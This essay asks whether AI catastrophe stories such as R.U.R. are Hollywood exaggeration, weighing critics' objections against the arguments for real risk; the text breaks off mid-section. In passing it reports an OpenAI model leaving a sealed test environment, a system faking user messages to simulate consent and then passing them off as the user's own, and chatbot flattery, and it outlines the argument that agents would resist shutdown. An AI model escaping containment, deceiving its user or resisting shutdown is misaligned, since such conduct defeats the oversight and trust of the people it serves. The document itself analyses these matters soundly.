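# Are stories of AI catastrophe Hollywood exaggeration? What fiction gets wrong and right about AI risk

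## What it means to call an AI warning "Hollywood"

In July 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, warned policymakers in Washington against acting on fears that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. "It's science fiction," he said in an interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

An AI catastrophe story is a work of fiction in which artificial beings kill, rule or displace humanity, or nearly do. Writers have told such stories since at least 1920, when the Czech author Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) brought the idea to people who had never thought about computer science. The Hollywood objection is the claim that one can dismiss a warning or a story about AI because it is sensational or resembles a film.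 It became common in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post about the danger from AI drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The question is whether such stories are too sensational to inform anyone's thinking about real machines, or whether some of them identified a real danger despite the exaggeration. The "Hollywood" objection is hard to assess because people mean several things by it, often at once. During 2026, Huang called the forecasts nonsense, unscientific and hurtful, and suggested that some companies use safety arguments to get regulation that suits them. These complaints need to be assessed separately, because a forecast can be hurtful or convenient for somebody and still be true.

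### Four complaints under one name

The simplest complaint is that the predicted outcome is too extreme. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. When the podcast host Ezra Klein cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science". He has a point, since Hinton himself told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", as *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears* (Scribner, 2026) notes. But the weakness of Hinton's estimate doesn't show that the chance is zero, which is also a forecast and needs its own grounds. The date matters too, because a person could agree with Huang about 2030 and have no idea about 2050.

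Other critics object to how the catastrophe happens in films. In the standard film, the machine becomes conscious, resents its makers and attacks them, usually in a humanoid body. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". Her employer campaigns about the dangers of AI, so people who worry about AI make this objection too.

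Anthropomorphism, or crediting a machine with human motives or feelings, also appears in factual accounts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4 model had hired a human online to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied about being a robot. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter cites the transcripts of the test and calls his version "wildly misleading".

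The objection that an AI would not be malicious works against the film villain, but the main arguments for AI danger don't rely on malice. The columnist Rich Lowry raises a different objection in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026). He writes that a hostile program would still have to launch missiles, build killer robots or release a virus, and that people could presumably unplug it if it had no physical means of acting. That is a fair objection, and it would need an answer even if the machine were indifferent to us. Lowry also thinks people are unlikely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, because they have seen how *The Terminator* ends.

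A third group worries that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. Huang calls existential fears a "distraction", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, but people who want more regulation than he does make a better case for the word. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent legislation against fraud, deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse imagery and the copying of artists' work. He cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of extinction may create a smokescreen for those harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears the people who will use AI to oppress and kill others.

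Ball's sharper point is that a story about a rebellious machine puts too little blame on the engineers. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed and reached Hugging Face, an outside data platform. News reports described the model as "going rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet.

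None of this bears on whether the long-range warning is true. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which catalogues sceptical arguments in order to rebut them, files the complaint under "Something Else Takes Priority" and replies that safety work isn't an either-or choice, because building safe machines also helps with present harms. That reply is a little too easy, since a legislature has limited time. But researchers can measure whether frightening talk crowds out other concerns, and neither side should assume the answer.

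Calling a warning "Hollywood" most naturally means that it resembles a film and is therefore false. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* quotes Huang as saying on a podcast, "Many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction, but it's not helpful." In a post included in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), President Trump dismissed talk of robots attacking people as a hoax.

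An example from physics, which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recounts in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), shows why the inference fails. In 1945, as American physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea sounds like the plot of a pulp magazine, but it had a basis in physics. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. The danger depended on whether each reaction would set off the next. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety, and were right. The idea's likeness to a pulp plot played no part in their answer. The bomb itself would have sounded just as fantastic a few years earlier, and it worked.

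Resemblance does not count in a warning's favour either. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, a segment for the American broadcaster NPR, ran under the headline "Hollywood saw it coming", which invites the same mistake in reverse. Or take the case in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). Its author, Steven Greenhut, remarks that a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, reads like a scene from *The Terminator*. The group counted 1,664 real-world incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system in some way. In one of them the system inserted fake messages from its user into the conversation, to simulate consent, and then told the user that the messages were the user's own. Whether that happened is a matter for the records, whatever film it brings to mind. (It is also a long way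 from killing anybody.)

Resemblance to fiction has one legitimate use, which is to prompt us to ask where a belief came from. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has capitalised on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. If so, audiences may find the warnings more believable than the arguments justify, which is a reason to examine the arguments. Cegłowski says the physicists at Los Alamos could trust their prediction because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable equations for AI, so the arguments about it will be harder to check.

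### Three questions about a story

Readers can ask three questions about any AI catastrophe story, and the answers are independent of one another.

A story about AI is not evidence about the future, because its author chooses what happens. Even a thousand novels in which a computer turns on its crew would contain no observations of real computers, though readers easily slip into counting them as cases. A story can describe a mechanism clearly enough for someone to check it against real systems, but the evidence then comes from checking, not from the story.

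One question is how the story affects people and governments. Javorsky recalls that in the early days of her institute's work on AI, every press article about it "had a Terminator in it". Huang's complaint that predictions of doom could scare young people away from college is also about the predictions' effects, not their truth. Surveys, experiments and archives can at least partly settle questions about these effects.

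Stories about dangerous AI may affect how AI models behave. Today's systems learn from enormous quantities of text, including fiction about murderous computers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training on descriptions of badly behaved AI makes models more likely to behave that way. Stories may also influence a model through its user, without changing its training. According to Scientific American, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who expect a chatbot to be manipulative can start a hostile feedback loop in which it acts as they expected.

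A story can fail completely as evidence and still matter in the other two ways. If a film's rogue computer works by methods that no engineer would accept, the film is worthless as a forecast. That remains true even if a president who watches it orders a review of the country's computer security, or the script ends up in the training data for the next model.

### How a language model works, and how it could do harm

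A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. To write, it picks a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, which no programmer sets by hand.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the numbers inside a model. The training software shows the model text, mostly from the internet, and scores its prediction of each next piece. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The software then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of pieces. To predict well, the model needs grammar, facts, and a sense of how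 people and characters tend to behave, including robots in novels. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a horror story as readily as a police report.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns this all-purpose mimic into an assistant with a particular character. Developers give the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and set it tasks whose results software can check. Each time, they adjust the numbers to make the behaviour that scored well more likely.

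A model acts as an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it work through a task in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or send an email, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and writes the next command, repeating this until the task is done. A command to delete a database is harmless as text in a chat window, but it can destroy data when software carries it out.

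Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would reject. It can arise because nobody writes a model's aims into it line by line. The podcast Clearer Thinking contrasts systems that developers have "grown" with systems they have "crafted". Training strengthens whatever scored well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. When Greenhut asked an AI agent about buying a vehicle and about a dispute he was having, it praised his decision-making and took his side. He told it to stop the flattery, and it turned inexplicably harsh. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Greenhut quotes, traces such behaviour to the fact that these systems "are trained on human approval"; praise scores well because people like it.

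The argument that leads from flattery to catastrophe is longer, and it is contested. An agent that has a goal and plans well has reason to gather money, computing power and access, and to avoid being shut down, because this helps with almost any goal, whether curing a disease or winning at chess. People who try to intervene then become obstacles, as do people who merely own something useful. The agent doesn't have to hate them, just as a road builder can drain a marsh without hating the frogs. Cegłowski, a sceptic, sums up the feared result as a machine that manipulates human beings or uses their bodies as raw material.

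One can dispute the steps of this argument. A model may not have the kind of stable goal that the argument assumes, or its developers may notice the problem and correct it in time. The most serious warnings are about superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, because it might then be too late to correct the problem. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI could kill us all* quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads research on the problem at the AI company Anthropic: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

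For most of the century since *R.U.R.*, all this was hypothetical, because no machine could plan or act well enough for its aims to matter much. R Street Institute reported that by September 2026 Bengio judged AI systems already able to hack and persuade well enough to do serious harm if someone or something turned them against human interests. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face showed some of that skill outside the setting its makers had planned. This partly answers Lowry's question about means, though breaking into a data platform through access that engineers had left open is still very far from ending humanity.

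## R.U.R.: how the robots come to destroy humanity in Čapek's play

*R.U.R.* is the first famous story in which robots kill everyone, but for most of the first two acts the characters talk about prices, orders, armies and the birth rate. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on a remote island and ships them all over the world. Čapek (1923) gives nearly everyone at the company a motive, and few of the motives are wicked. The 1923 text is an English acting version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, who cut some of the Czech original.

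### The decisions that lead to the revolt

Old Rossum, a physiologist, goes to the island in 1920 to study marine life, and in 1932 he finds a substance that behaves like living matter. He tries to make a dog and gets a sort of stunted calf, which dies within days. Then he spends ten years making a man, who lives for three days. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells this history to a visitor and says the old man wanted to prove that God was no longer necessary.

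Young Rossum, an engineer, wants to make a product, so he goes through human anatomy and leaves out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as the capacity to feel happy or play the piano. The resulting robots are strong and intelligent, remember everything and have no desires. When Domin asks the visitor what sort of worker is best from a practical point of view, she suggests an honest and hard-working one, but he tells her the best worker is the cheapest.

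The play's robots are made of flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes their ingredients in kneading troughs, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins in a mill. The visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes Domin's robot secretary for a woman and then mistakes his fellow managers for robots. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word to the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Seton Hill University's *RUR* credits Čapek's brother Josef with coining "robot".

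Domin wants to abolish work and poverty. He predicts that within ten years robots will make so much that goods will have practically no price, and people will live only to perfect themselves. When Alquist, the head of construction, points out that all the world's workers will lose their jobs, Domin agrees but carries on. Busman, who keeps the accounts, says a robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and runs at three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. He says any factory that doesn't buy robots at once will go under.

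Helena, who represents the Humanity League, which wants to liberate the robots, asks whether they ever show defiance. The managers admit that a robot occasionally throws down what it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The 1923 text calls this "Robot's Cramp", and a later translation calls it "Robotic Palsy". Helena takes it as a sign of a soul, but Domin considers it a manufacturing flaw, and the company grinds up the affected robots in a stamping mill. Domin believes Dr. Gall, the head of physiology, is working on the problem. Gall is actually developing pain nerves to protect the company's product, because robots feel almost no pain and keep breaking their fingers in machinery. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) describes the cramp as an unintended result of these nerves, but the dialogue doesn't support that, since the cramp already occurs while Gall is still developing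 them.

The second act takes place ten years later, when Helena is married to Domin. After workers in America smashed robots, people gave the robots guns to fight back, and governments later turned robots into soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, and Helena assumes that their commander ordered it. If she is right, the robots were obeying orders when they committed the worst atrocity before the revolt.

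Human births have stopped as well. Gall tells Helena that the universities are petitioning for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers are ordering robots "like mad". He says nobody has dared to demand a complete halt, and that people would stone anyone who did, because having robots do the work is so convenient.

Helena also contributed to the revolt by asking Gall to give the robots souls, hoping that they would not hate people if they were a little more human. He said he could change only their physiology, and three years before the revolt he secretly began making a few hundred robots more irritable. Domin says Gall did this because he loves Helena, but Gall says he did it for the experiment. One of these robots, Radius, works in the library, where Helena placed him so that he could read everything. On the morning of the tenth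 anniversary of her arrival, he smashes the statues, refuses to work and tells her that he wants to be "master over people". Under company rules, such a robot must go to the stamping mill, but Helena gets him an exemption.

That same morning she burns both copies of old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make robots. She wants the factory to close because she believes children have stopped being born now that the world no longer needs human labour. The men have kept the news of a robot revolt from her, and she doesn't know that they need the manuscript for protection. Robots cannot reproduce, so Domin planned to sail away on a gunboat with the formula and dictate terms to them. He also planned to open factories in every country to make "National Robots", whose makers would teach them to hate robots from anywhere else.

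The mail boat then arrives on time, carrying only leaflets ordering robots everywhere to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and go back to work. Robots have already boarded the gunboat. Busman tries to bribe the besieging robots with half a billion in cash and dies on a garden railing that his colleagues have electrified. The robots storm the house and spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

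A year later Alquist is the last human being. The robots have dug a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles running, and they have no room left for what they have made. Eight million robots have died during the year, and none will be left within twenty years. They beg Alquist to recover the formula, but he can't. Then he meets two robots, Primus and one who shares Helena's name. When he threatens to dissect one, each offers to die in the other's place, and he sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

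### Who is to blame

The managers argue about this while besieged in the drawing room. Alquist blames all of them, for pursuing profit and progress. Gall blames his alterations. Busman calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, which he considers "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots, which he doesn't think the company chose, because "It's the demand that controls the output."

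Busman's arithmetic is a poor defence of Gall, because one leader per million is enough if the other robots obey orders, as the company built them to do. The leaflet contains detailed orders for robots to carry out on receipt. Gall altered Radius, who leads the attack on the island. Charles Rubin, in The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), goes further and attributes the whole revolt to another altered robot, Damon. He did not appear in the version English audiences saw in 1923. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, explains that Selver cut Damon and gave some of his lines to Radius, so in the English version nobody knows who started the revolt.

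Gall's changes to the robots can't fully explain the revolt, though. The cramp appears ten years before the revolt, at least six years before he changes anything, and he didn't give the robots their guns.

### Theatre and causal claims

Some of this is there because it works on a stage. In the third act thousands of silent, identical faces surround the house, and after the massacre the robots march towards the footlights as if to walk into the audience. The speeches about the fall of man and the robots' hatred also serve the drama. Critics of AI catastrophe stories would call the hatred anthropomorphism, but Čapek has an excuse that most later writers lack, because his robots are living bodies on a simplified human plan and a scientist has deliberately made some of them more human. Their resentment has a cause inside the story, but it gives no reason to expect resentment from software.

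The lost manuscript is melodrama. The reviewer in The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) asked readers to imagine a tragedy that depends on "Mr. Ford losing the formula for his motors". The reviewer thought manufacture on that scale would need at least a hundred printed copies, and found the loss of a single manuscript harder to believe than the synthetic man.

The end of human births is harder to classify. Gall's only explanation is that people have become superfluous. In a fuller translation that The New Atlantis quotes, Alquist calls the world "Domin's Sodom" and says women won't bear children to superfluous men. This is a moral judgement and has no value as a biological explanation. Rubin correctly notes that birth rates have fallen steeply in technologically advanced societies, but that doesn't show that labour-saving machines caused the fall.

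Čapek makes a serious causal claim about the robots' buyers. Each factory buys robots because its competitors do, and each government orders robot soldiers because the others are arming. Any of them might prefer a world with fewer robots, but none can bring it about by refusing alone. This would be true even if the robots had no feelings, as long as they were cheap and useful. The claim is weaker in assuming that governments will never agree to stop. They sometimes do make such agreements. In 1925, four years after the play's premiere, governments signed a treaty against using poison gas in war.

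Čapek also answers Rich Lowry's question of how a hostile machine would get the means to do harm. The world already relies on robots as workers, soldiers and sailors when they seize its firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The managers have something like an off switch, since they can withhold the formula for making robots, but a robot can live for twenty years and the humans on the island have about a day left.

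The play also attributes the catastrophe to how the company handles warnings. Robots repeatedly develop a fault that looks like disobedience, and the company destroys them without finding out what is wrong. Its chief physiologist changes the product without telling his colleagues. The one robot who openly announces that he wants to rule people escapes the safety rule because the manager's wife feels sorry for him. None of these failures depends on the robots being made of flesh, and most would be familiar to an accident investigator.

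### War, revolution and the first audiences

Čapek wrote the play just after the First World War. Illness kept him out of the army, but in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse* the Czech novelist Ivan Klíma recounts that the war changed Čapek's writing, and finds little in the early prose of the anxious fantasy that came later. Jordan adds that the war's mechanical and chemical weapons appalled Čapek. Workers were meanwhile striking in unprecedented numbers, and the Bolsheviks had set up what they called a workers' state in Russia. Higbie argues that early audiences saw the robots as workers and connected their rebellion with those events. The text supports this reading, since the robots address their manifesto to "Robots throughout the world" and have a Central Committee after their victory.

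*R.U.R.* was first performed on 2 January 1921 in the Czech town of Hradec Králové. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, the performers ignored instructions to wait for the National Theatre in Prague, which fined them heavily. A local paper called the performance "quite impressive". The Prague production followed on 25 January, and within a few years the play was available in about thirty languages.

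*R.U.R.* opened in New York on 9 October 1922. Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022) reprints the praise that the American publisher collected, including Alexander Woollcott's description of "murderous social satire, done in terms of the most hair-raising melodrama". In that selection, John Corbin of the New York Times admires the play's intelligence and novelty, but Higbie went back to the reviews and found Corbin also complaining that the main theme, "whatever it is", doesn't carry through. The best short summary may be the one in Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922), which had an inventor going into "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". It captures the difference in scale between Frankenstein's creature, which kills a few people, and a factory that can supply every army in the world.

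The play started an argument in London about its meaning, in which Bernard Shaw took part. The Spectator (1923) reported that on 21 June 1923 the writer G. K. Chesterton told a full house at the St. Martin's Theatre that the play was about industry and capitalism, while the politician Commander Kenworthy thought it showed the madness of war and the need for internationalism.

Čapek answered such critics that year in the Saturday Review, a London weekly. He wrote that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted by Seton Hill University. Jordan gives more of the statement, in which Čapek explains that old Rossum stands for nineteenth-century scientific materialism, with its "foolish and obstinate wish" to prove God unnecessary. Young Rossum is the modern scientist, who has no interest in metaphysics and wants to manufacture. Čapek says the product of the human brain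 has then "escaped the control of human hands", and he calls this "the comedy of science".

By Čapek's own account, the play is about people losing control of what they make, and he also thought of it as a warning. Higbie quotes a letter in which Čapek told the actress Olga Scheinpflugová, whom he later married, why he had dropped an earlier ending in which the robots simply won. He had become afraid that his warning would save nothing, and that a human demagogue might lead "the ignorant mass man" as easily as Čapek had led his mechanisms.

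### What scholars make of it

The labour reading has the most direct support in the text, starting with the title. Higbie shows that the first audiences divided along the same lines, with labour partisans usually identifying to some degree with the robots and mainstream reviewers siding with the humans. But Čapek was not a revolutionary, and in a 1924 essay explaining why he was not a communist, he complained that communism's slogan was power rather than help. Kinyon sees the same fault in Radius, who talks about what robots deserve and wants to rule.

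Kinyon's own reading starts from the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave. Two people fight for recognition, and the winner makes the loser work for him. The winner comes to depend on that work, while the slave, by shaping things, gains the independence that the master has lost. Radius makes much the same point to Helena when he says that the robots can do everything and people only give orders. Hegel also argues that a victor who kills his opponent has nobody left to recognise his victory. Radius wants to be master over people, but he helps to kill all but one of them, and a year later he is pleading with the survivor.

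Kinyon's evidence is partly grammatical. Czech verbs don't need a subject pronoun, and Radius leaves out "I" until he says that he wants to be lord of humans. Čapek also knew this philosophy, having criticised Hegel and Kant in his doctoral dissertation. It is less certain that he had Hegel in mind when he wrote the scene, but the plot fits Hegel's ideas unusually well.

For Klíma, the central conflict is between Domin, who has a plan for all humanity, and Alquist, who thinks it better to lay one brick than to draw up plans that are too great. On this reading, Čapek distrusts anyone who wants to remake the world all at once, whether capitalist or revolutionary. His radical contemporaries objected that such caution would leave injustice in place, and they had a point. Domin is right that much work is degrading, and Alquist offers the people doing it little beyond a prayer that they return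 to it. George Orwell drew a narrower lesson. *Robots and Democracy* (Hurst, 2024) recounts that in 1937 he cited the play's ending as a picture of mechanical progress pursued for its own sake, almost as a religion. The robots' billion tons of useless coal illustrate the same idea.

In The New Atlantis, Rubin concentrates on materialism and dependence. He argues that even Helena, who pities the robots, shares the Rossums' belief that a person can be manufactured, since she asks a physiologist to make them souls. Domin wants to free people from depending on nature and on each other, but he leaves them depending on robots for everything. Rubin, who uses the play to argue against later writers on well-behaved AI, concludes that the revolt only makes it obvious that the robots were already in charge. Even if the robots had worked exactly as Domin hoped, people would have been unable to feed or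 defend themselves without them.

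## The dispute over R.U.R. among writers on moral machines

Charles Rubin wrote his essay on *R.U.R.* because he thought Čapek understood the problem better than the people working in 2011 on how to make machines behave well. His targets were the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. Yudkowsky's early term "Friendly AI" means a powerful AI designed to remain benevolent to humans. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008) is about machines built to make decisions by some moral standard. Rubin expected such writers to dismiss the play as "Hollywood". He took the word from Yudkowsky, who had a better argument for using it than most people who have used it since.

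### Why a hostile AI would not make speeches

Yudkowsky (2001) sets out the argument at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, starting from evolution. Natural selection assembles the many interacting parts of a complex trait such as resentment over a very long time, because the trait helps its owners leave descendants. Our ancestors lived in groups where tribal politics strongly influenced who ate and who got the best mates. Those who noticed and resented exploitation, and sometimes overthrew the chief, did well, and we have inherited their feelings. An AI has no such ancestors, so Yudkowsky thinks resentment would not appear in its code unless its programmers went to great trouble to reproduce the same pressures.

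He explains the speeches separately. Imagine four equally able people who want to be chief, twenty thousand years ago. One says openly that he wants the perks, and nobody has a reason to support him. Another wants to serve the tribe and judges her own abilities accurately, so she has nothing special to promise. A third also wants to serve, but honestly overrates himself. The last wants the perks and lies about it. People have evolved to detect liars, so the candidate who has deceived himself wins. Over many generations this favours people who sincerely believe that they seek power for everyone's good. For an AI to evolve the same habit, it would need rivals and allies, chances to lie, and something like a face that gives away what it believes. A mind without that history, Yudkowsky writes, is as likely to become biased in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. (He then qualifies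 this, because a faulty AI might well start to value some part of its own machinery.)

Yudkowsky argues that a machine might try to exterminate humanity, but it would not first announce that humans had had their time, like the dinosaurs, because "Only Evil Hollywood AIs do that." The dinosaur line comes from *The Matrix* (1999), which he calls an excellent film with unrealistic AIs. He was criticizing early science fiction in general, and Rubin applied the criticism to Čapek. It fits *R.U.R.* well enough, since in the fuller text that The New Atlantis quotes, the robot Damon lectures the last living man: "You have to kill and rule if you want to be like people."

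Yudkowsky says that Hollywood has "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things", but he does not mean this to reassure anyone. People picture a resentful slave and think about stronger chains, when by his account the battle is lost as soon as the AI stops wanting to be friendly. He also expects plain selfishness to be worse in a machine than in a person, because other instincts hold human selfishness in check, while a machine would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. In a list of film clichés about AI, he marks the newborn AI that takes over the world's computer networks in five minutes as fairly realistic.

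The argument fits *R.U.R.* less well than *The Matrix*, because Yudkowsky's rule is about minds designed from scratch, and Čapek's robots are simplified copies of human beings. It also fits today's AI less well than the kind Yudkowsky expected. A language model trained on human writing can pick up the pattern of resentment and self-justification without evolving the emotion, and researchers have since found that models can act out human-like motives in tests. Yudkowsky was too confident when he wrote "Guaranteed" of his prediction that a hostile AI would make no such speeches.

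### Treating stories as cases

Yudkowsky also objects more generally to treating events in a story as if they were observed cases that show what is likely, which he calls generalizing from fictional evidence. This objection would apply even to a story whose machines were perfectly realistic. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. He makes the full argument in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

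People who bring up *The Terminator* use it as a precedent, though few of them believe that it happened or will happen. When someone proposes building a very clever AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film, as if the war had really happened. Yudkowsky once caught himself reasoning this way. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a Vernor Vinge character who has the most advanced technology in his novel but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was making excuses for a fictional character.

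A novelist also has to follow one line of events, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many possibilities and say "I don't know" about the rest. Yudkowsky's essay includes a parody of a story written like a forecast, which would be unreadable at book length. The hero boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

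He measures the evidence needed to support all that detail in bits, each of which doubles the odds on a claim. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit claim, specific enough to start at odds of about one to 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one to 10³⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to one to four, and another seven would make them 32 to one in favour. The numbers are only illustrative, but nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim worth discussing. A person who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* starts the discussion without that evidence. The question also brings to mind a long war between people and machines, so the discussion turns to who would win.

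Yudkowsky gives fiction a little weight as evidence. If Vinge made Tunç weak because he expected such people to be weak, the choice is evidence of what Vinge thought and deserves as much respect as his judgement does. By that standard, *R.U.R.* is evidence of what an observant Czech writer thought about industry and war in 1920.

Films may influence what people think is likely, even people who never mention them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to think a scenario likely because it makes an entertaining story. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be very entertaining. If fiction has shaped our sense of what is realistic, we should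 give slightly less credence to dramatic scenarios and slightly more to boring ones.

People who make the Hollywood objection usually make only the first half of this correction. Bostrom thinks the whole correction could raise the total risk, because we may have wrongly ruled out disasters that would make bad films. (He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, from all causes, below 25%.) He is tentative about the bias itself, introducing it with "suppose" and calling the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

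*R.U.R.* contains two disasters. The robots' siege makes a very good story, with a warning by leaflet and a new Adam and Eve to replace us. The end of human births, which has been going on for some time while everybody lives in comfort, makes a dull one. A reader who corrects for good-story bias should take the siege less seriously and pay more attention to the comfortable life during which births stopped.

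### Unlikely stories and likelier outcomes

The complaint about detail applies even when every detail is likely, because the story as a whole can still be unlikely. If a story has eight details, each with an 80% chance of coming true regardless of whether the others do, the chance that all eight come true is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

Suppose five routes could lead to the same kind of outcome, and each independently has a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 23%. Someone could correctly call each route far-fetched and still be wrong to ignore the outcome.

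These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the eight details all depended on a single fact, they would come true or fail together, and the story would have an 80% chance of being true. The chance that at least one of the five routes happens can be anywhere from 5%, if they all happen together or not at all, to 25%, if no two can happen together. Routes to an AI disaster are probably correlated to some extent, because they all need AI capable enough to cause one, and a society that is careless about one danger is likely to be careless about the next. Treating them as independent therefore tends to give too high a figure. A pessimist can also invent routes as easily as a novelist invents details, so each 5% needs its own support.

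In *R.U.R.* a scientist secretly alters a few hundred robots made of flesh, and the manager's wife burns the only instructions for making more. Few people would expect that sequence of events, but people could lose control of machines they had come to need without any of those details. Proving Čapek's version absurd therefore barely lowers the probability of that broader outcome, and admiring it is no reason to raise the probability.

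### Wallach and Allen on science fiction

Wallach and Allen tell their own disaster story, summarised in *Moral Machines*, Yale Scientific's short review of their book. One day in 2012, blackouts spread along the American East Coast. National screening software treats them as possible terrorism and goes to its highest alert, which locks down airports and forces planes to land. Two planes collide in the confusion. Every program has followed its rules without any understanding of what it was doing.

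This is also fiction, and the arithmetic about details applies to it, but it resembles real events more closely than a robot siege does. *Moral Machines*, a longer and more critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the book on the 2003 blackout, when software and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene.

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, an article published before Wallach and Allen's book, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) say flatly that advanced robots will not "enslave or exterminate us, in the best traditions of science fiction". Their main reason is that people have always adapted to their technology, though this doesn't guarantee that they always will. They call some popular fears far-fetched, but they think even these point to what badly designed technology could do. They also consider it a safe bet that the disasters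 in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* will not have happened by their "sell-by dates" of 2029 and 2199.

Their own examples are small in scale. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he had nearly reached the Pacific. When he tried to buy petrol with it, a computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked the card, and he had to telephone a person to get the block removed. Allen and colleagues then ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. They write that a machine that does harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but this does little to protect the people it harms. They therefore want machines that can recognise possible harm and choose accordingly, whether or not they have minds.

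The book's last chapter, which Wallach read from in a talk printed as Wallach (2010), returns to science fiction. The chapter opens with invented headlines about robots marching on Washington for their civil rights and a robot army facing charges of genocide. Wallach and Allen ask whether such headlines will appear this century or are "merely fodder for science fiction writers", and they leave the question open. They complain that there is very little work on how to build moral decision-making into machines compared with the amount of writing about speculative futures. They fear that legislators will find it hard to tell problems that need attention from worries based on speculation. This is a mild version of the complaint that talk of catastrophe is a distraction, made by two people who take the behaviour of machines very seriously.

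### Rubin's five friendly robots

Rubin concedes that *R.U.R.* has "Hollywood" elements, including the resentful speeches. He defends the play by arguing that its human characters cannot agree on what a good robot would be, and he counts five competing ideas.

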